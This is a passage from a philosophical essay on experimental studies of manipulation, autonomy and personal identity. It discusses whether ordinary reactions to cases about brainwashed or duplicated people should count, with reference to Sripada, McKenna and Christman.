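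Neither the hamster study nor the experiments about Derek asked whether a duplicate's values are its own. A child who thinks that memories aren't copied might well think the same of convictions, but the story stipulates that the copy has Ines's pacifism, and that child would be denying it. Some adults who feel uneasy about the fresh copy may be doing the same without noticing, because they don't quite believe that a recording could carry a conviction.

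### Whether ordinary reactions should count

A philosopher might dismiss these findings because most people could be wrong about autonomy. Sripada considers two versions of this objection, both about free will. The first is that ordinary people lack the training to imagine the stories correctly. But many participants did imagine Bill with an undamaged mind, and they tended to call him free, as compatibilist philosophers had predicted. The second is that the argument from manipulation should rest on principles, not on reactions to cases. Sripada answers that the general arguments against free will apply equally to people who haven't been manipulated, so anyone who relies on those arguments no longer needs the stories.

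Historical theorists can't use general arguments of that kind, because they want to show that Beth differs from Ann. They can offer their own principles, such as McKenna's suggestion that brainwashing takes away an opportunity to shape one's values. But McKenna found that principle by asking what would explain our reaction to a brainwashed Ann\*, so any weakness in the reaction also weakens the principle.

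If an argument depends on people's reactions, it matters whether those reactions are stable. The extra paragraph about Bill made people much readier to call him free, although Dr Z had done nothing different. What Bill knew is plainly relevant, so this change doesn't show that they were merely fickle. The effect of calling a hamster Dax is harder to defend, because a name doesn't change what a machine can copy. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* uses experiments to investigate a similar question, whether inconsistent judgements about identity come from cognitive bias or from a kind of sensitivity. For Beth, the useful test would be to tell readers as explicitly as possible that nothing of her old outlook survives. If they still denied that her devotion was her own, historical theorists would have better evidence than they have now.

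Christman's later theory ties a person's life story partly to shared meanings, so what ordinary people think can matter even if they are mistaken. If most people are willing to say that Derek hugged both women, they may also understand a copy who says "I spent twenty years among the wounded", though Christman would still require her story to fit the evidence.
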